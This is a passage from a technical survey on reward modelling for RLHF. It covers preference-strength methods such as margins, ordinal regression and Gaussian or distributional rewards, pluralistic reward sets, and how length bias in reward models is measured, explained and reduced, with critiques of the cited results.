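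Later papers still use the margin from *Llama 2* as a baseline. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compared it with ordinary Bradley-Terry training, using a language model with 7 billion parameters. On a role-playing test, the margin raised pair accuracy from 70.4 to 71.0 percent, and from 73.8 to 75.3 percent when the training data also included general conversations. The paper's calibration test leaves out both the margin and the ordinary Bradley-Terry models, so it doesn't show how the margin affects calibration.

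In theory, a margin should harm calibration. Suppose that 70 percent of annotators choose A, 30 percent choose B, and all their ratings carry a margin of 1. The average loss is lowest at a gap of 1.43, which the logistic function converts to 81 percent. With a margin of 3, the prediction rises to 96 percent. A single temperature can't correct this if different pairs carry different margins.

HelpSteer2 instead multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of preference, which has the same effect on the average loss as repeating each comparison that many times. This also changes what the model predicts. If 70 percent of annotators strongly prefer A and 30 percent slightly prefer B, the weighted share for A is 87.5 percent. That overstates how many people would choose A, though it may be a sensible measure of how much they would gain from it.

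A third method converts each rating into a target, for example 95 percent for the strongest preference and 65 percent for the weakest. The formula is the same as for vote shares, but the targets are guesses, because one annotator's strong preference doesn't show that 95 percent of other annotators would agree.

### Ordinal regression and ties

*Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that all three methods rely on hand-picked numbers and that none of them models how people choose a rating. It replaces them with ordinal regression, an established statistical method for ordered categories. Thresholds divide the range of possible reward gaps into sections, one for each rating, and are learned together with the network.

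With only three possible answers and a threshold t on either side of zero, the probabilities are:

P(A better) = σ(gap − t)

P(B better) = σ(−gap − t)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A better) − P(B better)

If t is 0.4, a gap of 0.85 gives a 61 percent chance that an annotator prefers A, a 22 percent chance that they prefer B and a 17 percent chance of a tie. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded answer. For a tie, the loss is lowest at a gap of zero, so training on ties leads the network to give similar scores to equally good responses. The HelpSteer datasets have seven ratings, from −3 to 3, which require six thresholds, or three if the thresholds are symmetric around zero.

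Vote shares can also include ties. Fang and colleagues counted each tie as half a vote for each response. But they discarded pairs with evenly split votes, which removed the clearest examples of responses that deserve equal scores.

The scores can grow without limit, as they can with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the learned thresholds can grow with them. The researchers therefore added a penalty on large thresholds.

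They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and compared the ordinal method with the margin, weighting and fixed-target methods. The mirrored version had the highest average accuracy in three of six comparisons on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench. Its largest lead over the best older method on RewardBench was about 4 points, with Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2. With Mistral-7B, weighting the loss did better on both datasets. The ranking of the older methods also varied between comparisons.

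Only one of the paper's comparisons includes ordinary Bradley-Terry training. With Llama-3.1-8B and HelpSteer2, the Bradley-Terry model misranked 433 RewardBench pairs and the ordinal model misranked 282. The average gap on the misranked pairs was also smaller for the ordinal model, at 0.50 compared with 3.83, which the researchers describe as better calibration.

The figures don't support that conclusion. Dividing all the ordinary model's scores by 7.6 would produce the same fall without correcting any of its 433 errors. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores small, while eight epochs of training let the gaps between the ordinary model's scores grow. Showing that calibration improved would require comparing predicted probabilities with observed choices.

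The ordinal model predicted strength of preference better than models trained with the three older methods, to which the researchers fitted thresholds after training. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact rating 29.7 percent of the time and came within one level 72.5 percent of the time. The best of the older models reached 16.1 percent and 48.7 percent. Random guessing among the seven ratings would be exactly right 14 percent of the time.

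More detailed ratings seem to help even without learned thresholds. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) assumes that graded answers average out to the true probability of preference, so each grade can serve as a fractional target. In its experiments, finer scales gave more accurate reward models than binary labels, on data similar to the training data and on data from other sources.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

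A reward model trained on vote shares can show disagreement only by giving the two responses similar scores. A 70 percent share might mean that one answer is slightly better and everyone judges it in much the same way. It might also mean that the answers are very different and people's opinions of them vary widely. A Gaussian reward model tries to separate the two cases by predicting a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s for each response. The probability that someone prefers A is:

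P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so this is Thurstone's model with a separate variance for each response.

Preference pairs can't determine both the means and the standard deviations. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten. A 70 percent share fits a difference of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1 as well as it fits a difference of 5.2 with a combined spread of 10, so the predicted variance has no fixed scale.

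Fang and colleagues fix the scale with anchors. Two yes-or-no labels record whether a response's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes the low one with a probability of 84 percent and the high one with a probability of 50 percent. The mean of its quality distribution is then 1, because half of the distribution lies above 1. The low threshold is one standard deviation below the mean, because 84 percent of a normal distribution lies above that point, so the standard deviation is 2. If the response passed the low threshold 98 percent of the time, the mean would still be 1, but the standard deviation would be about 1.

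One anchor would fix the zero point but not the scale, because multiplying every standard deviation and every mean's distance from the threshold by the same factor would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

Since public datasets rarely have such labels, the researchers generated them with an existing Skywork reward model or with one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges. They set the thresholds so that a quarter of responses fell below the low one and a quarter above the high one. They added a loss for the anchor labels, weighted by 0.1, to the vote-share loss. The table shows RewardBench results for models with 8 billion parameters.

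| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref Brier score | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on vote shares | 72.6% | 0.203 | 87.1% | 0.130 |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 78.3% | 0.178 | 88.2% | 0.119 |
| Gaussian, Skywork anchors | 82.9% | 0.151 | 88.0% | 0.129 |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | 80.7% | 0.164 | 88.8% | 0.117 |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 83.1% | 0.158 | 87.6% | 0.132 |

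Anchors improved both measures on MultiPref, but on HelpSteer2 only the DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors did better than no anchors. On the PPE votes, the anchored models trained on HelpSteer2 were about 1 point more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model and had better Brier scores (0.229 to 0.234, compared with 0.248).

Some of these gains may come from the extra information in the anchor labels rather than from the variance. The Skywork model that supplied anchor labels scores 93.1 percent on RewardBench, and the baselines were not trained on its labels. But the trained models did not simply copy their teachers, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 81.7 percent, less than either model trained with its anchors.

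The meaning of the predicted variance is also unclear. The anchor labels come from a single score given by an outside model, so a response near a threshold gets a definite yes or no even if people would disagree about it. The anchor loss therefore trains the predicted variance to reflect the network's uncertainty about that score, and only the vote shares reflect disagreement among people. Anchor labels from several human annotators would match the theory better.

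The researchers then used the reward models trained on MultiPref to train a small policy, and measured quality with another reward model. The Bradley-Terry models trained on vote shares and on majority labels selected similarly good responses in best-of-n. During PPO, the policies trained with the majority-label model and the unanchored Gaussian model soon deteriorated, while those trained with the anchored models remained stable. This agrees with the earlier argument that the size of the gaps matters more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, though it is one small experiment without human judges.

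### A probability for every score from 1 to 9

A normal distribution has one peak, so it can't show that half of the annotators consider a response excellent and the other half consider it poor. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses a distribution that can take any shape. A language model reads the prompt and response, and its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the next token become the probabilities of nine possible scores. The chance that A beats B is the total probability of all combinations in which A's score is higher:

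P(A over B) = sum over scores i of P(A scores i) × P(B scores below i)

Suppose response A has a 60 percent chance of scoring 7 and a 40 percent chance of scoring 4, while response B always scores 5. A then beats B 60 percent of the time. Training maximizes the logarithm of the probability that the chosen response outscores the rejected one. Equal scores count as a failure, so the loss still pushes the scores of two similar responses apart. The developers rank responses by average score, which is 5.8 for A and 5 for B.

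The basic method needs only ordinary preference pairs. A second version, called region flooding tuning, also uses a label of "good", "normal" or "bad" for each response. It directs the probability towards scores of 7 to 9 for good responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones, so a score gives some indication of absolute quality.

When the researchers replaced their loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. On the role-playing test with mixed training data, their basic method reached a pair accuracy of 74.4 percent, which rose to 75.8 percent with quality labels. Bradley-Terry reached 73.8 percent, or 75.3 percent with a margin. The accuracy gain over ordinary Bradley-Terry training is consistent but modest, and adding a margin can achieve much of it.

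The calibration results look far more impressive, but some of the improvement would probably have come from any training on preferences. The baseline was Qwen2.5-32B, a general language model that had not been trained as a reward model. The ECE on RewardBench was 26.7 percent for the baseline, 10.6 percent for the basic method and 5.2 percent with quality labels. The test compared predicted quality levels with labels checked by GPT-4o and people, so it doesn't measure how well the model predicts the share of people who prefer one response to another.

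### When one score cannot represent a divided population

A single score per response can match any vote share on one pair, but it may fail with three responses, even if there are no preference cycles. Suppose 70 percent of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 30 percent rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 70 to 30. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, if A beats B and B beats C with 70 percent of the votes each, A must beat C with 84 percent. The best compromise predicts 64 percent for the two neighbouring pairs and 76 percent for A against C. Two reward functions, one for each ranking, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, reproduce every vote share exactly.

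*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this idea to a weighted set of reward functions. Each function votes for the response it scores higher. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if, on every pair, the weighted share of votes for a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Training requires preferences from several annotators per pair, but not their identities.

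Finding a perfectly calibrated set of functions is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares, but an approximately calibrated set can be small. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error on a pair with vote share p would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 0.031 for eight annotators. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed depends on the permitted error and not on the number of annotators. They also prove that removing functions with extreme preferences reduces calibration only slightly.

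In practice, they train the first reward model on the vote shares and each later one on the errors that remain, choosing new weights for the whole set after each addition. They trained sets of eight models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B. On unseen prompts, two to four models were enough for a lower squared error than the best possible single reward function, and the gains levelled off at about six.

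This is a gain in calibration, but the baseline is easy to beat. It is a theoretical function that always predicts 100 percent for the majority's choice, so its squared error is 0.09 on a pair split 70 to 30. A Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares could predict 70 percent for that pair and have no error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a set of reward functions predicts vote shares better than one well-calibrated score. The researchers did not compare accuracy, which they consider meaningless when the goal is to match the whole population.

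The stronger reason for using a set of reward functions is that the developer can train a separate policy on each one. The developer can then let users choose a policy, show them several answers, or pick a policy at random for each request according to the weights. This preserves coherent points of view that a single score would merge. However, it requires training several reward models and policies instead of one of each. The functions also may not correspond to real groups of people, because many mixtures of preferences produce the same vote shares.

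## Why rewards correlate with response length

Reward models often give longer responses higher scores, and policies trained with them tend to write longer responses. In one 2023 experiment, a policy's average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens during reinforcement learning. A correlation between length and reward isn't necessarily a fault, because a longer answer may explain more. Whether it is a fault depends on its cause, and its apparent strength depends on how researchers measure it.

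### Pooled correlation, within-prompt correlation and length bias

Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- The pooled correlation compares length and reward across all responses in a dataset, whatever their prompts.
- The within-prompt correlation compares only responses to the same prompt. Researchers compute it for each prompt and then take the average.
- The length bias is the change in reward when a response gets longer but the quality of its content stays the same.

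Both correlations run from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship. An invented example shows how far apart they can be.

| Prompt | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | 20 words | 1.0 |
| What is the capital of Peru? | 40 words | 0.8 |
| How does a refrigerator work? | 300 words | 3.0 |
| How does a refrigerator work? | 500 words | 2.7 |

The longer response gets the lower score on both prompts, and the within-prompt correlation is −1, but the pooled correlation is +0.88. The pooled figure comes almost entirely from the difference in scores between the two prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine. Subtracting 3 from both refrigerator scores would leave every predicted preference the same but change the pooled correlation to −0.98.

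The two correlations also differ on real data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) scored 64 responses to each of 512 prompts with five reward models. The absolute correlation between reward and length averaged 0.32 when they pooled all responses and 0.10 within prompts. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-n, which only compares responses to the same prompt.

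Even a within-prompt correlation doesn't show that length itself affects the reward. Suppose a 100-word answer explains two of the three causes of a war and scores 1.0, while a 150-word answer explains all three and scores 1.6. Length and reward are positively correlated here. An editor then cuts the longer answer to 100 words without losing any content, and its score rises to 1.7. The extra 50 words had lowered the reward by 0.1, so the length bias is negative. Measuring length bias requires changing the length while keeping the content the same.

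A single correlation coefficient also doesn't show how the relationship between reward and length changes as responses get longer. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fitted a flexible curve to the scores of a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. Reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. The same reward model could therefore show a strong correlation on short replies and almost none on long ones.

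### Always choosing the longer response

The simplest check on a preference dataset is to count how often the chosen response is the longer one, which doesn't require a reward model. This share is the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer response. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) calculated it for three datasets in *A Long Way to Go*, and Zhao and colleagues give it for Anthropic's data.

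| Dataset | Source of labels | Always choosing the longer | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Stack Exchange | Upvotes on answers | 59.6% | 70% |
| RLCD | Automatic | 63.1% | 80% |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | People | 58% | 70.1% |

In RLCD, a language model wrote each pair of responses under different instructions, and nobody judged which response was better. For example, the prompt for the response meant to lose included a request for unhelpful output.

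On these datasets, the rule's lead over random guessing is 40 to 50 percent as large as the reward model's, so the rule is a more demanding baseline than 50 percent accuracy. A dataset on which the rule scores near 50 percent could still have length effects, because a preference for long answers to some prompts could cancel a preference for short answers to others.

Zhao and colleagues also split the Anthropic test pairs by whether people had chosen the longer response. A reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B ranked 80.7 percent of pairs correctly when people had chosen the longer response and 56.9 percent when they had chosen the shorter one. A reward model based on Gemma-2-9B ranked 80.9 and 47.6 percent correctly, so it did slightly worse than guessing on pairs where people had chosen the shorter response.

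These figures imply that the two models scored the longer response higher in about 65 and 69 percent of all pairs, while people chose it in 58 percent. Even a good model can be expected to pick the longer response more often than people do. If 58 percent of people preferred the longer response in every pair, the most accurate model would pick it every time, because that would match the majority. The split shows that the scores depend on length or on something that accompanies it, but it can't show that the dependence is unjustified.

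### Length and reinforcement learning in 2023

Researchers had noticed for years that RLHF makes responses longer but mostly treated it as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal and colleagues tested how much of RLHF's improvement came from length. They trained reward models and policies on WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD, all from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. To measure how reward correlated with length among responses to the same prompt, they sampled eight responses to each prompt.

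| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average length after PPO | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| The same share with a stronger penalty | 15% | 57% | 19% |

The researchers calculated the shares by sorting responses by length into groups spanning 20 tokens each and comparing the average reward before and after PPO within each group. On WebGPT, responses of similar length scored hardly any higher after training, so almost all of the gain came from longer answers.

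The trained policies' answers were so much longer on WebGPT and Stack Exchange that few groups contained responses from both before and after training. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which kept the lengths closer together. The Stack Exchange result may also understate the role of length, because the answers there were already close to the maximum length the researchers allowed and had little room to grow.

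This calculation can attribute an increase in reward to length even when the added text is useful. If a policy learns to add a useful example to every answer, its answers move into a longer group, and the whole increase in reward counts as "due to length". The low shares show that the policies rarely got higher rewards without writing more, but the extra text may still have been useful.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that contained only the length of the response:

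reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is highest when the response matches the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. A panel of language models designed to imitate human annotators compared the policies trained on this reward with the starting policy on 500 prompts.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
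| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length formula and no penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight responses from the starting policy | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The formula did about as well as the reward models, which had learned from tens of thousands of comparisons. The judges may have favored longer answers, as the researchers acknowledge, but training for length must have changed something else as well. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the formula wrote 118 tokens on average and won 56 percent of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight responses gave 141 tokens and won only 48 percent. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to reach the target with more descriptive text. The formula did worse without the penalty on WebGPT and RLCD, which fits this explanation.

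### Attempts to break the link

The researchers first tried to stop the growth in length during PPO. They strengthened the penalty, rescaled the rewards, subtracted reward for long answers, or left out answers above a length limit. Compared with standard PPO, these measures always lowered the reward and often made answers much shorter, but the answers were almost always still longer than before training. The last two measures often stopped the reward from rising at all. These results suggested that the reward models were the source of the problem, so the researchers also changed how they trained those.

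| Reward model training | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation | Stack Exchange accuracy | Stack Exchange correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Balanced lengths | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |
| Extra mismatched pairs | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.43 |

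Balancing the data by length meant discarding pairs until the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter, and by similar amounts. The reward model trained on balanced WebGPT data predicted preferences little better than guessing. On Stack Exchange, the balanced model still predicted preferences, and the policy trained with it wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training. The judges preferred this policy's responses to those of the standard PPO policy 57 percent of the time.

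Adding mismatched pairs, in which the losing response answered a different question, gave the best accuracy. Training on these pairs encourages the reward model to check whether a response fits its prompt, although the researchers hadn't designed them to reduce the influence of length.

These reward models are old, and their rewards correlate with response length far more strongly than those of current models. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them recent, and found within-prompt correlations of 0.17 or less on general prompts.

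### Why longer responses get higher rewards

Longer responses may earn higher rewards because they often contain more of what people want. Stiennon and colleagues note that judging a summary means weighing brevity against coverage, and that their policies had learned to write longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered their largest policy's win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, to about 65 percent. Length accounted for about a third of that policy's advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

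The explanation also fits what happens when annotators judge harmlessness. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and its rewards had a within-prompt correlation with length of about −0.3. PPO with this model did not make responses longer. A short refusal is often the most harmless reply, so the sign of the correlation seems to depend on which quality annotators judged. A network that favored long text regardless of its training data would have done so here too.

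Annotators may also favour length for its own sake, perhaps because a long answer looks thorough to someone who doesn't read it closely. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, include this possibility in a causal diagram of reward modelling. They scored 4,000 responses with a reward model trained on Anthropic's data and found that scores rose with length. In their account, annotators' preference for length affects the labels, and the reward model learns to use length as a shortcut. The labels on held-out pairs reflect the same preference, so a reward model that uses the shortcut can still predict them well. The problem appears only when a policy starts to produce text in which length and quality are no longer correlated.

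A third explanation is that length is the easiest difference for a reward model to detect. Two answers to the same question may be about equally good, or differ in a factual detail that a small model can't check, but their lengths are easy to compare. Singhal and colleagues looked for signs of this by training reward models for five epochs and recording the average reward gap of each training pair. Most gaps stayed close to zero, so the models learned little from most pairs. Where the gap was large, the model had usually favored the longer response, whether or not people had chosen it.

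A weak pattern in the labels can produce a strong correlation between reward and length, because a correlation measures how much of the variation in reward goes along with length, whatever the size of that variation. If length were the only available feature, the 55.7 percent figure for WebGPT would imply a reward gap of just 0.23 in favour of the longer response. Suppose differences in length make rewards vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, and everything else the reward model has learned adds independent variation of 0.29. The correlation is then 0.72. If the model learned more about content, so that the other variation rose to 0.9, the correlation would fall to 0.32 without any change in the effect of length. A correlation of 0.72 may therefore reflect how little else a reward model has learned as much as how strongly it favours length.

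The researchers suspected that the reward models learned to rely on length from a small number of easy pairs in which the better response is also longer. Their experiment only partly supports this. When they trained on low-confidence pairs alone, the correlation between reward and length dropped from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack Exchange, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD.

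### Desirability and amount of information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose a way to separate what length adds from what it doesn't. They split the quality of a response into two parts and assume that they add up:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that a judge would accept the response. It covers properties such as correctness, consistency and politeness, and by definition doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response given the prompt, measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is. It usually grows as a response gets longer. On this account, length raises a response's chance of winning only through the information that comes with it.

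In a test of the first part, GPT-4 answered 805 user instructions in different ways and then judged each answer against its ordinary one. One version repeated the ordinary answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information, and it won less than half of its comparisons. Answers deliberately written to be biased, illogical, contradictory, offensive or full of unrelated detail lost much more often than they won, although their measured information was similar. Answers written to be logical or relevant won more than half.

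To test the second part, the researchers asked for concise or detailed answers without asking for any change in correctness or tone. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary answers beat concise ones, which matches their ranking by measured information. A prompt that asked for relevance, logic and detail together raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50 to 70 percent.

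The repetition test rules out a judge that simply counts words. But a judge with a mild preference for length could still reject an answer pasted three times, because the repetition is an obvious defect. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of useful information, since a paragraph of irrelevant facts is hard to predict and therefore counts as informative. If judges don't prefer such a paragraph, the theory can attribute this to low desirability, but then the explanation depends largely on desirability, and the formula becomes hard to refute.

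The judge in these experiments was also a prompted language model. A reward model trained on preference pairs might judge differently, and so might people. In one example from Hu and colleagues, a model was asked whether a tweet was offensive and wrote an essay of more than 500 words on the difficulty of the question. GPT-4 preferred the essay, while people preferred a much shorter answer.

### How to tell the causes apart

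The three explanations lead to different predictions about padding, which is text that lengthens a response without adding anything useful or introducing an obvious flaw. Researchers could test these predictions by showing people and a reward model the same pairs, each with an original response and a padded version.

| Cause | People's choice | Reward model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Longer responses carry more information | No preference for the padded version | No preference for the padded version |
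| Annotators favour length itself | The padded version | The padded version |
| The network uses length as an easy cue | No preference for the padded version | The padded version |

The causes can operate together, so real results might fall between these rows. The comparison with people is essential because a reward model that favours padding could be accurately reproducing its annotators' preferences or introducing an error of its own.

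In a 2020 experiment close to this design, Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. Other people and the reward model then chose between the original and the edited version.

| Edits | People chose the edited version | Reward model scored the edited version higher |
|---|---|---|
| All improving edits | 84.1% | 82.8% |
| Improving edits that shortened the summary | 76.4% | 62.6% |

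Over all edits, the reward model chose the improved summary almost as often as people did. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the model chose it 14 percentage points less often than they did. A model that sided with the majority would normally choose the edited version more often than individual people, so siding with the majority doesn't explain this gap. This is good evidence that the reward model had learned to rely on length more than its annotators did.

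People also chose the shorter versions less often than edited versions in general. They may have mildly preferred longer responses themselves, or the edits that removed text may have improved the responses less. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Singhal and colleagues balanced preference datasets so that length no longer predicted the label. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length then disappeared, and so did most of the reward model's accuracy. This suggests that the original model had depended on length, although balancing also left less training data. On RLCD, the correlation remained at 0.62 after balancing. That reward model was probably responding to content that is more common in longer answers, such as specific suggestions, so the information explanation fits better here.

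People's preferences about length complicate tests for length bias. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs on which annotators disagreed and found that the most common cause was length and level of detail. Zhao and colleagues doubt that human preferences are entirely independent of length, and note that users sometimes explicitly ask for longer answers. If preferences do depend partly on length, a correlation of exactly zero between reward and length is the wrong target.

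### Newer reward models that penalize verbosity

Quality is easier to hold fixed in mathematics, because an answer is right or wrong however long the explanation is. Fein and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For each problem, they had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write up to 100 solutions, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times longer, averaging 477 words.

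Each reward model had to rank the correct solution above the incorrect one, first in its concise form and then in its verbose form. A model that ignores length would do equally well both times. The older model in the test is OpenAssistant's, built on the language model DeBERTa. The others are three Skywork models from 2025 and an Allen Institute for AI (AI2) model that Malik and colleagues trained.

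| Reward model | Concise correct answer ranked first | Verbose correct answer ranked first | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AI2, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. It ranked the correct solution first 84 percent of the time when that solution was much longer, so its high score reflects a bias toward length rather than mathematical ability. The four newer models identified most correct solutions but penalized the verbose ones. The AI2 model ranked an incorrect solution above a verbose correct one in 44 percent of problems.

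The same reward models look quite different when researchers measure correlations. The table gives the pooled rank correlation on RewardBench 2 and the within-prompt correlations for general instructions and GSM8K problems, with 64 responses per prompt.

| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within prompt, general instructions | Within prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
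| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AI2, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

On the pooled measure, all five models seem to favour long responses. The AI2 model has the third-highest pooled correlation, yet it penalized verbosity most in the controlled test. Among responses to the same prompt, the newer models' correlations on GSM8K are close to zero, probably because a policy's ordinary solutions to a problem differ much less in length than a solution and its padded version.

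Fein and colleagues think the reversal happened because efforts to remove the older preference for length from the training data went too far. The test doesn't establish this, because it includes no version of the newer models trained on data that wasn't curated this way. The base model also affects the size of the drop in accuracy, since the three Skywork models share a training pipeline but fell by different amounts, from 7.5 to 13.9 points.

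Some of the penalty may be deserved. The rewriting prompt asked for additional context and a thorough account of every step, which few people want for a simple sum, and a small language model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer text. Fein and colleagues require only that length cause no difference in reward between equally correct answers, so that verbosity alone never leads a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. Measuring how far the newer models fall short of this standard would require checking every step of the rewritten solutions and repeating the test with those that contain no errors.

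## Methods for reducing length bias and their side effects

Developers can reduce length bias by changing the preference data, how the reward model learns from the data, or the finished model's scores. Any of these methods can overcorrect, because length is partly a sign of content that people want.

### Changing the preference pairs

The most direct correction is to discard pairs until length no longer predicts which response people chose. In Anthropic's data, people chose the longer response in 58 percent of pairs, so a developer would have to discard 16 of every 100 pairs to leave 42 in which the longer response won and 42 in which the shorter one did. Matching the sizes of the length differences too would mean discarding more. The longer response won in every discarded pair, sometimes because it was better, so the reward model is trained on fewer examples of useful detail. When Singhal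 and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons, accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent.

Developers can also try to reduce length bias by adding training pairs. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) further trained five existing reward models in two ways. One followed RRM, a 2025 method that adds artificial pairs to balance the data. The other mixed ordinary pairs with pairs that contrast a response with a rewrite, such as a longer or more confident version. On the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting, average accuracy rose from 52.5 to 56.7 percent with RRM and to 54.5 percent with the rewrites.

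Fein and colleagues found that the Skywork and AI2 models penalize verbose correct solutions, so the curated data behind recent open reward models seem to have overcorrected for length bias. A developer who discovers this after training has to retrain the model or correct its scores.

### Separating length from quality during training

In 2023, Shen, Zheng and colleagues trained two networks together as a "product of experts". The main expert, with 7 billion parameters, is meant to learn what people want, while the second, with 560 million, is meant to absorb the effect of length. They gave the smaller network a higher learning rate, because small networks with large updates tend to learn coarse patterns, and added random noise to its input to obscure the meaning of the text.

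The method multiplies the strengths that the two networks assign to a response, which is the same as adding their scores. The loss for a pair is then:

loss = −log σ(main gap + length gap)

Suppose people chose the longer response and the second network already scores it 1 point higher than the shorter one. Before the main expert has learned anything, the combined model predicts this choice with a probability of 73 percent, so the gradient on the main expert's score gap has a magnitude of 0.27, compared with 0.50 without the second network. If people chose the shorter response, the magnitude is 0.73. The main expert therefore learns most from choices that length doesn't explain. After training, developers discard the second network and use only the main expert's scores.

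On Anthropic's data, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for a BLOOMZ model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for a LLaMA model. PPO lengthened the responses of an Alpaca policy by 34 percent with an ordinary reward model and by 14 percent with the main expert. In human evaluation, the policy trained with the main expert had a win rate of 57 percent against the one trained with the ordinary model, with ties counting as half a win. Accuracy did not fall; it was 66.9 percent for the ordinary BLOOMZ model and 67.5 percent for the main expert.

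However, nothing in the loss makes the second network learn length in particular. In a test of different network sizes, a second network with 7.1 billion parameters ranked 66.7 percent of pairs correctly. Always choosing the longer response achieves 58 percent on Anthropic's data, so a network that large must have learned about content too, which leaves less for the main expert to learn.

ODIN, a 2024 method by Lichang Chen and colleagues, models the role of length separately. It trains one network with two output layers, whose combined scores have to predict people's choices. Training also pushes the first layer's score to correlate with length and the second layer's score not to. The developer then uses only the second layer's score to train the policy.

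ODIN measures the relationship with a linear correlation, but Zhao and colleagues found that reward rises steeply up to about 100 tokens and then levels off. Their 2025 method, FiMi-RM, learns the curve from the reward model itself:

1. Train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, which picks up the length bias in the data.
2. Train a small network that receives only the length of a response and predicts its reward.
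3. Train the reward model further, with a penalty on any correlation between its rewards and the small network's predictions. Switch between the two networks every eight updates, so that the curve follows changes in the reward model.

In the third step, the reward model's loss is:

loss = average of −log σ(gap) + |correlation of the reward with the reward predicted from length|

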